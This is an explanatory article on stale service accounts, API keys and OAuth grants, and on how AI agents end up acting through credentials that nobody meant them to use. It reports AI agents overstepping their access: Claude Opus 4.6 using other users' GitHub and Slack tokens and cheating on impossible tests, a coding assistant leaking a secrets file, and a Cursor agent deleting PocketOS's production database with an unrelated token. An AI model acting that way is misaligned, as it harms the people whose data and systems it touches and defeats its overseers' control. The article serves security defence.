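# Stale non-human identities as a source of unintended AI agent authority

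## What is a non-human identity, and when is it stale?

A non-human identity is an account or other identity that lets systems recognise a piece of software rather than a person. Microsoft's *What are non-human identities?* includes apps, bots, scripts and AI agents among the software that uses them. For example, a program that backs up a database every night has one, as does a service that sends a shop's order confirmations. People create these identities for a purpose, which may end when the company closes the shop, replaces the program or cancels the project. The identity often keeps working after that, because somebody has to remember to remove it separately. An identity that outlasts its purpose in this way is stale, and any software that can still reach its credentials, including an AI agent, can act with authority that nobody intends it to have any more.

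### One request from start to finish

Software proves its identity with a credential, a secret or token that another system can check. For example, a program might read a company's scanned invoices from a storage bucket (an online folder) on Google Cloud, Google's service for renting computing. An administrator first creates a service account. Google Cloud describes service accounts as "non-human users", and this one is the program's identity. The administrator then gives the account permission to read the bucket by assigning it a role. Finally, the account gets a pair of matching keys. The program holds the private key, which is its credential, and uses it to sign messages. Google Cloud stores only the public key, which it uses to check the signatures.

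When the program needs an invoice, four things happen:

1. The program writes a short statement that names its service account, signs it with the private key and sends it to Google.
2. Google checks the signature against the public key and sends back an access token, a string of characters that works for a short time. Google is the issuer here: it creates credentials and can withdraw them.
3. The program sends its request for the file to the storage service, with the token attached.
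4. The storage service, which is the relying service, checks that the token is genuine and has not expired. It also checks that the account's role covers this bucket. If both checks succeed, it returns the file.

The last step contains two decisions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which determines whether the rules allow it. A genuine token is proof only of who is making the request.

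No step in the request above checks whether the company still wants anyone to read the invoices. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body), the central question for any service is whether an agent may perform this action, for this party, "at this time". Here, the answer to "at this time" comes from the token's expiry and a role that an administrator assigned, perhaps years earlier. If the role remains after the reason for it has gone, the service still returns the file.

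The access token is also a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it. Google Cloud warns that if one application passes its token to another, the recipient can use it in the same way.

### The main kinds

Industry lists of non-human identities tend to mix identities with credentials. Cloud Security Alliance's *We Are Fixing the Wrong Problem in Non Human Identity Security*, for instance, groups service accounts and automated agents with API keys and OAuth tokens. The difference matters because one identity can have several credentials. A Google service account can have up to ten keys, and revoking one leaves the others working.

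A *service account* is an account that a program uses inside a larger system. At Google it has no password and belongs to a project rather than an employee. An administrator can let a person or another service account impersonate it, so the program it was made for may not be the only party able to act through it.

An *API key* is simpler, just a string that the service issues and the program sends with each request. Often no separate account is visible behind it, and the only sign that the identity exists is a line on a settings page.

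*OAuth* is a standard that lets a person or an administrator allow an application to act on their account without giving it their password. Their standing consent is called a delegated grant. The application typically receives a short-lived access token, which it sends with each request, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer. When the access token expires, the application exchanges the refresh token for a new one without asking the person to consent again.

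A *build-pipeline secret* is a credential that an automated pipeline uses to install new code on live servers after testing and packaging it. Engineers call this process CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, contrasts long-lived credentials stored in the pipeline's configuration with short-lived tokens that the pipeline obtains when it needs them.

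A *workload identity* is narrower than a service account. According to IBM's *What is nonhuman identity?*, a service account identifies an application over time, while a workload identity identifies one running instance of it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, mentions SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to workloads, as one possible way to identify AI agents.

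### AI agents and tool servers

South defines an AI agent as an AI system that takes actions based on decisions its model makes while running. Booth and colleagues add that it does so with limited human supervision. To the relying service, an agent is a client application like any other, as South points out, so it needs the same kinds of credential.

Unlike the invoice program above, which fetches the files specified in its code, an agent works out its next request from its task and what it has read so far. Surapani and colleagues observe that four parties can then be distinct: the one that chooses the action, the user who wanted the task done, the software that holds the credential, and the service that receives the request.

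Agents usually reach other systems through tools, such as "look up a supplier" or "send an email". A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which South describes as leading in adoption. The agent authenticates itself to the tool server, which then authenticates itself separately to the service behind it. South notes that MCP had not fully standardised this second connection and that developers often built their own solution. The credential for the supplier database may therefore be stored on the tool server, where the agent can use it without seeing it. An agent's authority is what it can actually do with all the credentials it can reach, including those it can use only through a tool server.

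No settled standard yet defines what an agent's identity should contain. Booth and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether that information should be fixed or change with each task. NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), still lists the project's status as soliciting comments.

### Two conditions for staleness

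An identity is stale when its purpose has ended and a relying service still accepts its credentials. Both conditions have to hold.

Many identities have a fairly concrete purpose. Google Cloud advises administrators to treat a service account as part of the application or machine it serves and to manage the two as one unit. On that view, the account's purpose ends when the application's does. If an administrator disables the account the same day, the identity is not stale, even if nobody deletes the account for months.

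The two conditions require different evidence. An engineer can test whether a credential still works by sending a harmless request with it. Whether its purpose has ended depends on what the people responsible still want, which may not be recorded anywhere.

Staleness is harder to judge when applications share an account. Suppose two applications use one service account and the company retires one of them. Google Cloud warns that it may then be unclear whether the account can be retired too. By the definition above, the account is not stale, because the remaining application needs it. But it may well keep permissions that only the retired application used, which is a separate problem from staleness.

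Several other words describe identities in poor condition, and each of them can apply without the identity being stale.

A *dormant* identity has not been used for some time. A company might keep an account for restoring its systems after a disaster and use it only once a year, in a drill. The account is dormant between drills, but it is not stale because it still has a purpose. An account can also be stale without being dormant, as when a scheduled job keeps using it to produce a nightly report for a department that closed last year.

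An *orphaned* identity has no person or team responsible for it. If the engineer who looked after the payroll export leaves and nobody takes over, the export's account is orphaned. It is not stale, because the export is still needed to pay staff.

An *over-privileged* identity can do more than its job requires. For example, some Google Cloud services create a default service account. Unless the customer prevents it, this account may receive a role that lets it read and change everything in the project. A program that only reads one file may be running under that account.

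An identity is *leaked* when its credential has reached someone who should not have it, for example because a developer pasted an API key into public code. The key may belong to a service in daily use.

These conditions can occur together, and a leaked key to a stale, over-privileged account is worse than any one of them alone. They still need different fixes. The owner of a leaked key that is still needed has to replace it, an orphaned account needs an owner, and a stale identity needs to be removed.

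### OWASP's "improper offboarding"

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit organisation best known for ranked lists of security risks. Its Non-Human Identities Top 10 for 2025 ranks "improper offboarding" first, above leaked secrets, over-privileged identities and long-lived secrets.

The project revised that entry on 4 April 2025, in a change recorded on GitHub as *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025). It defines improper offboarding as the "inadequate deactivation or removal" of non-human identities, such as service accounts and access keys, that are no longer needed. It then gives three ways in which this typically comes about:

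- A company retires an application or takes a service offline, which leaves the identity unneeded and unused. OWASP gives "stale" and "dormant" as the common names for this.
- The original owner leaves and the identity stays active without a new one ("orphaned").
- An administrator or developer who has seen the credentials, and who is often not the owner, leaves the organisation without revoking them ("partially offboarded employee").

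OWASP's category is wider than staleness. An identity whose owner has left, or whose credential a former employee remembers, may still serve an application that the business depends on. OWASP advises decommissioning the identity if nobody needs it, and otherwise transferring it to a new owner and replacing the credentials that the departing employee could reach. But OWASP also treats "stale" and "dormant" as synonyms, which leaves no word for an account that is active but no longer needed, such as one that produces a nightly report nobody wants.

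The terms vary even within the entry. One of its scenarios concerns a retired service whose Kubernetes cluster (a group of machines running packaged software) still has active service accounts. The heading described these accounts as "orphaned" before the revision and "dormant" afterwards, though the scenario itself did not change. In *Decommissioning Orphaned and Stale Non Human Identities*, an article OWASP lists as a reference, Glozshtein (2024), a security vendor's product director, uses "orphaned" for an identity that is no longer in use but still enabled. Her example is an application that a company connects for a single data migration and then forgets, which would count as stale by the definition above. A figure for "orphaned" identities can therefore mean quite different things depending on who collected it.

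OWASP ranked the risks by scoring each on four criteria. It rates improper offboarding as easy to exploit, widespread, hard to detect and severe in its technical impact. Each of these is the top score on the three-point scale in OWASP's *ランキング基準*, a Japanese translation of the project's ranking criteria, so another entry could tie with improper offboarding but not outscore it.

The entry on GitHub explains the ratings. An insider, or an attacker already moving through the network, can easily work out which credentials to use. Organisations seldom use even the offboarding features they have. Security teams lack effective tools for finding leftover identities, and the available methods rely on incomplete information that is slow to compile.

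The exploitability score assumes that the organisation already has the weakness and that the attacker knows enough to use it, and the impact score assumes the worst case. The scores leave out the likelihood of any particular attack and the circumstances of any particular organisation. According to *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025), contributors from five security companies did the ranking using breach data, industry reports and their own experience. First place is therefore a judgement by experts, whose employers sell security products, about how bad the weakness is where it exists, not about how often stale identities lead to breaches.

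### An invented example: the invoice-matching agent

The following case is invented. A manufacturer runs an AI agent that compares suppliers' invoices with the company's purchase orders and approves the ones that match. On 1 March the company hands this work to an outside accounting firm, and the team that runs the agent switches it off. Nobody does anything about its five credentials.

| Credential | Where it is kept | Relying service | What it allows |
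|---|---|---|---|
| Key to a cloud service account | The agent's configuration | Cloud storage | Reading and writing files in the invoice archive |
| API key | The agent's configuration | Finance system | Looking up purchase orders and approving invoices for payment |
| Refresh token, from an employee's consent | The agent's token store | Mail provider | Reading that employee's mailbox, through new access tokens |
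| Deployment token | The build pipeline | Hosting platform | Installing and starting new versions of the agent |
| Tool server's token | The tool server | Supplier database | Looking up and changing supplier records, including bank details |

All five credentials were used only for invoice matching, which makes this case simpler than most real ones. The consent that lets the agent's application access the employee's mailbox no longer has a purpose, but the mail account itself still does, because the employee still works at the company and needs it.

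On the morning of 2 March, the identities behind these credentials are stale. They are not dormant, because the agent used them two days earlier, or orphaned, because the team that ran the agent is still there. Nothing has leaked, but each of the five relying services would still carry out a request made with these credentials.

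## How does a credential outlive the service it was issued for?

The finance system in this example would still approve a payment on 2 March because the agent's key is still on its list of valid API keys, with the same permissions as before. The team switched off a program on a different machine, but nobody removed the key from the finance system's list.

Credentials generally outlive services because the records that make them work are kept outside the program that uses them. The issuer has a record that the credential is valid, and the relying service has, or looks up, a record of what its holder may do. The program has only a copy of the credential, so deleting the program destroys at most that copy. The credential keeps working until somebody changes one of the records or it reaches an expiry date that the issuer set in advance.

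tianpan.co's *Credentials Residue*, a practitioner's essay on retiring AI agents, compares this with removing an ordinary feature from a website. The feature consists almost entirely of code in one repository, so undoing the code change removes it. Most of what an agent depends on is elsewhere, in vendors' settings pages, cloud access policies and monitoring tools. Some of it comes into being only while the agent runs, such as a search index that the agent sets up the first time it needs one, and so never appears in the configuration files that engineers use to build and dismantle systems. The essay estimates that deleting the code removes "maybe a fifth" of what the agent created. That is a guess with no count behind it.

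### A retired service leaves its account and keys

Suppose the company shuts down the program that reads scanned invoices from a storage bucket, and deletes the machine it ran on. This destroys the machine's copy of the private key, but not the copy a developer once downloaded to a laptop. Google Cloud still has the service account, the role that lets the account read the bucket, and the public half of the key pair, so anyone with the private key can sign a new statement and get a new access token, as the program did.

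Systems other than the cloud provider may also have a record of the agent. The leftovers listed by tianpan.co include roles in data warehouses, subscriptions to message queues and storage policies that name the agent's role. A database often has its own accounts and passwords, so a program's database login can keep working after an administrator deletes the program's cloud account.

Some workloads have no stored key. Instead, the issuer has a rule that lets any workload use the account if another trusted system confirms that it has a certain name. Retiring the workload doesn't remove the rule, so if someone later deploys a different workload that matches the rule, it gets the old workload's access.

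### A disabled agent leaves grants, schedules and webhooks

A team that disables an agent usually stops the process or removes the agent from a menu. This doesn't revoke the consents that people gave the agent, which are recorded in other companies' systems. If 200 employees connected their calendars, the calendar provider still has 200 delegated grants on record after the agent stops, and the agent's token store still has a refresh token for each.

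Records of an AI assistant's access to a service can be scattered across several places. *New OAuth connections to Atlassian MCP failing with "Invalid context provided"* (Mendes, 2026), a complaint on Atlassian's user forum, describes an attempt to repair a faulty link between the AI assistant Claude and Atlassian's MCP connector. Starting afresh meant disconnecting Atlassian in Claude's settings, revoking the OAuth grants on one page of an Atlassian profile and deleting API tokens on another. Mendes reported that existing connections still worked, while every attempt to create a new one failed at the consent step. This is one user's account of a bug, but it fits how OAuth works, since consent happens once and later requests do not go through it again.

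New consent rules may not apply to old grants. In January 2026, Google extended a consent screen to more of the apps that work inside Google Chat, so that people could choose which data an app may access (Google, 2026). The screen applies only to new grants, and existing ones stay as they were.

Schedules and webhooks also remain when the agent stops, though they are not credentials, because other programs store them. A schedule is an entry in a scheduler, a separate program that starts a job at set times under a stored identity. A webhook is a standing request, stored by another service, to send a message to a given address whenever something happens, such as the arrival of an invoice. It often comes with a shared secret that the receiver uses to check who sent the message. Some senders give up on an address that stops answering, but others keep trying, and a new program that takes over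 the address will receive the old agent's messages.

### A deleted build job leaves secrets and registry tokens

A build job that publishes software has records in three places. A file in the code repository describes the job. The repository's settings store the token as a secret, and the package registry, where other programmers download the software, holds the record that makes the token valid.

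If an engineer deletes the file that defines an automated job, the job stops, but its secret stays in the repository's settings, where other jobs in the same repository may be able to use it. Even if the engineer also deletes the secret, the package registry still accepts the token it contained from anyone with another copy. Only a change at the registry, such as revoking the token, prevents this. A later section discusses a case involving an npm token belonging to Cline, an AI coding tool.

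After a breach in April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, warned customers that compromised secrets may still give access to their live systems even after they delete a project or their whole account (Vercel, 2026). Customers have to replace the secrets before deleting the project. This order also matters because the project's settings may be the only list of the secrets it used.

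Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reports that the settings of a Vercel project commonly include database passwords, cloud keys, payment keys, tokens for GitHub and npm, and keys for AI models. It says a project usually has 10 to 30 settings, and concludes that a customer with 50 projects could have 500 to 1,500 credentials on the platform. It gives no source for the per-project figure, and the total counts every setting as a credential, although some are not.

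### A deprecated tool server leaves its users' upstream tokens

Shutting down a tool server ends its connections to agents, but the grants that let it use upstream services remain on record at each service, one for every user who connected an account there. Developers often build the upstream connection in their own way, as South observes, so the administrator of a retired server cannot count on a standard command to list and revoke its tokens.

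Such servers tend to accumulate valuable tokens. Arcade (2026), a company that sells software for connecting agents to other services, gives two reasons. An agent often works while its user is away, so the platform stores refresh tokens centrally. Its designers also cannot predict which tools a user will want, so they request broad permissions at the start. Arcade presents its own product as the remedy, but its description of the problem is consistent with South's point that long tasks can outlast the first access token and need a way to renew it.

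Disabling an integration and revoking its access grants are separate steps. The agent product Hyperagent connected to outside services through a platform called Composio, which had a security incident in May 2026. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that Hyperagent then disabled every integration that ran through Composio, and no data flowed through them from 23 May. Composio also revoked the OAuth authorisations at the outside providers "where possible", and Hyperagent checked those revocations itself. Hyperagent had no confirmation that anyone had misused a token. If the companies had only disabled the integrations, users would have seen them switched off while the providers still accepted the tokens.

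### Why the tokens go on working

How long a leftover credential survives depends partly on its type. For refresh tokens, the rules on expiry vary by issuer.

Airtable (2024), an online database service, makes each refresh token valid for 60 days. When an application uses one, Airtable issues new tokens and the old refresh token stops working. An application that refreshes every month therefore never loses access. A retired application's access ends by itself within 60 days of its last refresh, provided that nothing else uses the token.

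Airtable also revokes a token if an application tries to refresh with an old one after a short grace period. This rule can cut off a thief while the application is running, because both will eventually present the same token. Once the company has retired the application, a thief with the last token, and with the application's OAuth password where the issuer requires one, could keep renewing it without interruption because the application no longer presents the same token.

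A password change can also end a grant by accident. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that when a user's password changes, the company revokes tokens for certain products, including those that let an application read the user's mail. Access to other data may continue. Trend Micro's claim that OAuth tokens survive a password change is therefore too general.

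A service that receives an access token can ask the issuer whether it is still valid, in which case a revocation takes effect at the next request. But many access tokens are self-contained: the issuer writes the account, permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it. The service then checks the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This is faster and works even when the issuer is unavailable, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires.

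Suppose the issuer grants a one-hour token at 9:00 and an administrator disables the account at 9:10. A relying service that checks only the token will accept it until 10:00. That delay is minor, but if the token lasts a year, the relying service needs its own list of tokens to refuse, or the issuer has to replace its signing key, which also invalidates everyone else's tokens. Stronger login checks do not necessarily help in the meantime. Tanium, a security vendor, points out that services may not repeat multi-factor authentication, such as a code from the user's phone, on each request an application makes.

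A credential can also be used to obtain others. A cloud key can be used to get access tokens, an administrator's account can be used to create new keys, and anyone who can read a mailbox can request password-reset links for accounts registered to it. Whether revoking the original also revokes the later ones depends on the issuers. If a different company issued the later credential, it usually has no record of the connection. tianpan.co describes a typical chain for a retired agent, in which an OAuth application uses a service account that has a key to a search index. Removing one of these leaves the others valid.

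A credential is a string of characters that people and programs copy into configuration files, logs and nightly backups. Deleting it removes only the copies that somebody finds, while revoking it disables every copy at once because they all depend on the same record. If an engineer restores a backup made before the service was retired, the service comes back with credentials that may still work.

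### Why nobody removes them

Companies have an easier time with departing employees, because the personnel department knows an employee's last day and can use it to start closing accounts. Software often has no such date. A pilot project loses its budget, or users drift to a replacement over several months, and no one declares that the old program's purpose has ended.

The person who created a credential may have left by the time someone asks what it is for. In a hypothetical example from tianpan.co, an auditor asks, six months after an agent's retirement, why an unfamiliar application can still read the company's shared mail and documents in Google Workspace. Engineers find no trace of it in the codebase because they deleted the agent's code. A former product manager finally remembers a prototype that summarised meetings. The usual places to look for an explanation disappear along with the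 program. Closing the creator's own accounts doesn't close the service accounts they set up, which are separate.

Even an engineer who suspects that an account is stale has reasons to leave it alone. If another program depends on it, deleting it causes a failure that day, and everyone can see who caused it. This risk is greater when several programs share the account. Leaving the account in place usually does no visible harm, and if an intruder uses it two years later, few people will blame the engineer who didn't delete it.

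### The invoice agent's five credentials

On 1 March, the team for the manufacturer's invoice-matching agent stopped a process. The table lists the records that remained, with at least one left behind in each of these ways.

| Credential | Record that keeps it valid | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Key to a cloud service account | The account, its role and the public key, at the cloud provider | It works until an expiry date, if the company set one |
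| API key | The finance system's list of keys | It works until an expiry date, if the key has one |
| Refresh token | The employee's consent, at the mail provider | It depends on the provider's rules |
| Deployment token | The hosting platform's list of tokens | It works until an expiry date, and the pipeline's settings still contain a copy |
| Tool server's token | The supplier database's list of accounts and tokens | It works until an expiry date, and the tool server can still use it |

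The refresh token is the most likely to expire on its own. If the mail provider followed Airtable's rules and the agent last refreshed its access on 28 February, the token would expire on 29 April. If the provider were Google, the employee might end the access sooner by changing a password. The finance system's API key, which can approve payments, has no expiry date unless somebody set one.

The tool server is easy to miss because it is a separate program from the agent the team switched off. It may still be running with its token for changing suppliers' bank details.

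### Context.ai and Vercel, March to April 2026

Context.ai makes AI agents for businesses. In June 2025 it released a consumer product, AI Office Suite, in which people worked with agents on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (19 April 2026), users could also let the agents act in their other applications through another company's service. Context.ai had OAuth tokens for this purpose.

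In March 2026 the company found an intruder in the part of Amazon's cloud where it ran the product. It says it stopped the intrusion, hired the security firm CrowdStrike to investigate and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It then closed the cloud environment, the hosting service and "associated resources" to "fully deprecate the consumer product". It does not mention revoking its users' grants at that point.

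In April, Vercel gave Context.ai information about a breach at Vercel. Context.ai then concluded that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some consumer users in March, and appeared to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and chosen "Allow All" for permissions. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access.

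According to Vercel, the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the same person's Vercel account. From there the intruder reached an internal environment and decrypted settings that customers had not marked "sensitive", including credentials for the customers' own systems. Vercel told an initial group of customers to replace their credentials immediately, and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It has since closed the incident, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it made "sensitive" the default for new settings. One employee's consent to an AI product had exposed companies with no connection to that product, and revoking the consent could not invalidate the credentials that the intruder had already read.

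How the intruder first got into Context.ai is less certain. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* reports that security researchers traced the breach to an infection on 17 February, allegedly on a Context.ai employee's device, with malware that steals saved passwords. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) treats that link as unconfirmed.

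Neither Context.ai nor Vercel says when the intruder used the stolen Google token, or whether that was before or after Context.ai shut the product down. Context.ai says the theft came before the shutdown but doesn't give the exact day of the shutdown. Trend Micro dates the token's use to March and marks this as confirmed by both companies, although neither company's bulletin contains that date. Even if March is right, the shutdown seems to have happened in the same month, so the order would still be unknown. Trend Micro also relays one customer's report that OpenAI warned him on 10 April about a leaked key that he had stored only at Vercel. If the key came from this breach, the intruder was inside Vercel by then, but could have first used the token either before or after the shutdown.

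Whether the grant was stale depends on whether the intruder used the token before or after the shutdown. If the intruder used it afterward, Google was still accepting a credential for a product that no longer existed, which is staleness as defined here. If the intruder used it earlier, this was the theft of a credential for a product that was probably still in use, although the phrase "fully deprecate" may mean that Context.ai had begun to wind the product down before the intrusion.

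It is also unclear how long Google would have kept accepting the stolen tokens. On 19 April Vercel urged Google Workspace administrators to check immediately for Context.ai's application, and Wiz published instructions for checking whether each user's token was still active and for revoking the grant. Both may have been precautions. Arcade reports that Context.ai's OAuth application was taken down after the incident, which would normally end its tokens, but gives no date. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told The Hacker News that on 27 March Google had removed from its store a Context.ai browser extension, which contained a separate OAuth grant for reading users' Google Drive files. Removing an extension from a store does not by itself revoke the consent that users have already given.

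On either timeline, closing Context.ai's servers could not revoke tokens that the intruder had already copied. Revoking them required a change at Google, where the grants were recorded.

The intruder was a person or group, and neither company reports that an AI agent misused the token. Arcade notes that the attack involved no manipulation of a model and no flaw in MCP. The Record reports that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he believed AI had "significantly accelerated" the attackers, but he inferred this from their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems.

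## How does an AI agent come to act through a stale credential?

A stale credential has no effect until a program sends a request with it. The manufacturer in the invented example has five stale credentials on 2 March, and an AI agent could use one in any of four ways. The retired invoice agent may start again because nobody removed the schedule or webhook that starts it. Another agent that is still in use may find a credential in a file while working, or may be able to use one through a shared configuration or a tool server. An agent run by somebody outside the company may also find one.

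When a step fails, an agent may look for another way to finish its task, and that can lead it to a credential nobody meant it to use. Ordinary scripts can use stale credentials too, but they usually stop with an error message after a failure.

An incident is a confirmed case of this failure only if the credential's purpose had ended, the relying service still accepted it, and an AI agent made the request. Published reports usually make clear that the credential worked and that an agent used it, but they seldom mention whether anybody still needed it.

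### The retired agent starts again

Suppose a scheduler starts the invoice agent at six every morning. The team stops the process on the afternoon of 1 March, and at six the next morning the scheduler starts a new one with the same credentials in its configuration. A webhook can also restart the agent. Some hosting platforms run a program only when a message arrives for it, so the agent looks switched off between messages because no process is running. If invoices were still waiting in a queue when the team stopped the agent, the next machine to run the agent's code will pick them up.

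A script with this credential would approve invoices that the outside accounting firm is also handling, and the company might pay a supplier twice. But scripts tend to break when the systems around them change. If the accounting firm moves the purchase orders to its own system, the script's lookup fails and it approves nothing. An agent might instead search the employee's mailbox, find a copy of the order in an old email, and approve the invoice on that basis.

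Arrakis Security, a security vendor, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and that an outsider could still have started about a quarter of these dormant agents through an unsigned webhook. The receiver of an unsigned webhook does not check who sent the message, so in some cases anyone who knows the address can start the agent. The sender needs no credential because the agent uses its own. If the agent treats the message as part of its task, the sender also has some influence over what it does.

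Some of these dormant agents may still be needed, for example to run once a quarter. The figure is the number of agents that somebody could start, whether or not anyone did.

### A current agent finds the credential

Developers often keep a project's credentials in a plain text file, typically named .env. The program loads them as environment variables, named values it can read while it runs. A coding agent usually runs commands on the developer's machine with the developer's access, so it can read the same file. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, lists other places where credentials sit unencrypted on machines that run agents, including the folder for Amazon cloud keys, the history of typed commands and the configuration files for MCP servers. Credentials from cancelled projects can remain in any of these places.

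An agent may read everything, whereas a script reads only the variable that its code names and stops if that variable is missing. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* describes a case that the security company NordLayer observed. An engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed code changes. The project's instructions pointed it to an access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and a token for the personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service.

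The assistant then worked in a fresh copy of the project that did not have the file, so it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. Afterwards it acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. TechRadar reports that the extra credentials were exposed, but not that the assistant logged in with them. The incident is still relevant here because the assistant continued when the file was missing, whereas a script would have stopped.

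### Claude Opus 4.6 and other people's tokens

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes two incidents in which a model went further and used what it found. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published this report on the model's testing with the model in February. Its staff had been using trial versions for their own work during the late stages of training.

In one incident, a user asked the model to open a pull request (a proposal to merge new code) on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. It searched an internal system instead of asking the user to log in, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced there, and used it. Anthropic writes that the model was aware the token belonged to a different user.

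In the other incident, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, the workplace messaging service, on the computer it was running on, and used it to send a question from its user's account, in a public channel, to a bot that answers questions about the knowledge base. Anthropic notes that it had intentionally given the model broad permissions on that computer. Those permissions allowed the model to read the token, but nobody had asked it to post under the user's name.

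In both cases, a script would have failed with an authentication error or a missing-tool error. The model used both tokens, and both evidently worked. Anthropic does not report whether either token was still needed for its original purpose. "Misplaced" describes where the GitHub token was, and its owner may have been using another copy every day.

It is hard to tell how common this was. Staff submitted hundreds of observations of all kinds. Anthropic also had a monitor, built on the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, check about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. It found occasional further incidents, including more cases of "aggressively acquiring authentication tokens", but Anthropic gives no count. The incidents also involved several trial versions of the model, which may have behaved differently from the released one.

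Anthropic tested this tendency more systematically by giving models tasks that could not succeed as intended. On a set of impossible coding problems, Opus 4.6 cheated 50% of the time with minimal instructions and 23% of the time when asked to report unreasonable tasks instead. In another test, the model operated programs through their windows and buttons. Anthropic made the intended solution impossible and left an obviously unwanted shortcut open, such as credentials for getting past a login page. Opus 4.6 took these shortcuts slightly less often than Opus 4.5, but it found other unapproved workarounds more often than earlier models did, even when its instructions discouraged them. For instance, when asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself and sent it.

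Instructions had some effect in coding and much less in tests that used graphical interfaces. Anthropic says it changed Claude Code to reduce the problem.

Anthropic's later reports are less specific on this point. The company writes that Claude Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties". Neither statement shows whether newer models use other people's tokens less often.

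### PocketOS, April 2026

Two months after Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 report, Cursor, an AI coding agent running that model, deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its customers' live data. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. The database was on Railway, a company that hosts applications. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

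The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into what Crane calls a credential mismatch, which he does not explain further. It then tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of disk storage.

The agent needed a Railway token to delete the volume. It looked for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, from the command line. The agent sent Railway a single request with the token, and Railway deleted the volume, which contained the production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

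A script that encountered the same mismatch would most likely have stopped. A script for managing domains would have used the token only for that purpose. The token's extra permissions became dangerous when a program that could choose its own requests found the token.

Crane and Railway disagree about why a token for domains could delete a database. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning it allowed everything. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, and that a project token could also be limited to one environment. Crane's token was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make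 the choice obvious.

Both may be partly right. The workspace and project tokens that Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to restrict what it can do. A token limited to the staging environment could not have touched the production database, but it might have been useless for managing the domains of live services. Abdelwahab mentions a separate OAuth option with finer permissions, which he says is for other companies' applications.

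The request looked normal to Railway. Abdelwahab writes that the agent "got the same answer a CI job would have" (CI jobs are the automated build jobs described earlier).

The data was eventually recovered, but at first it seemed lost. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. The backups attached to the volume also disappeared from view. More than 30 hours later, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old backup, and he was rebuilding his customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

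On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. Railway kept separate disaster backups in another location, and has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API. Articles published before the recovery, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, describe PocketOS as running on the old backup with large data gaps.

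Sources also differ on the date. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane places the deletion on a Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, which makes it 24 April.

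After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation, and it produced what he calls a confession, in which it said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules in its instructions. Many retellings quote this as evidence of what happened. But a language model writes such an explanation afterward, in response to a question, and the explanation may not match what led to the action. Railway confirms the request, the token and the deletion, but the claim that the agent believed it was deleting a staging volume rests on the agent's own text.

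The token was valid, but the agent used it for something other than its purpose. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports whether that purpose had ended. If PocketOS still used the token to manage its domains, the token was over-privileged and carelessly stored, but not stale. Crane also blames the failure of the agent's written rules, which the next section covers.

### A current agent inherits the credential

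An agent can also get a stale credential without searching for one. At startup, many agents load a configuration file that lists their tool servers, often with the credentials for them. If a developer builds a new agent by copying an old one's file, the new agent starts with the old agent's connections.

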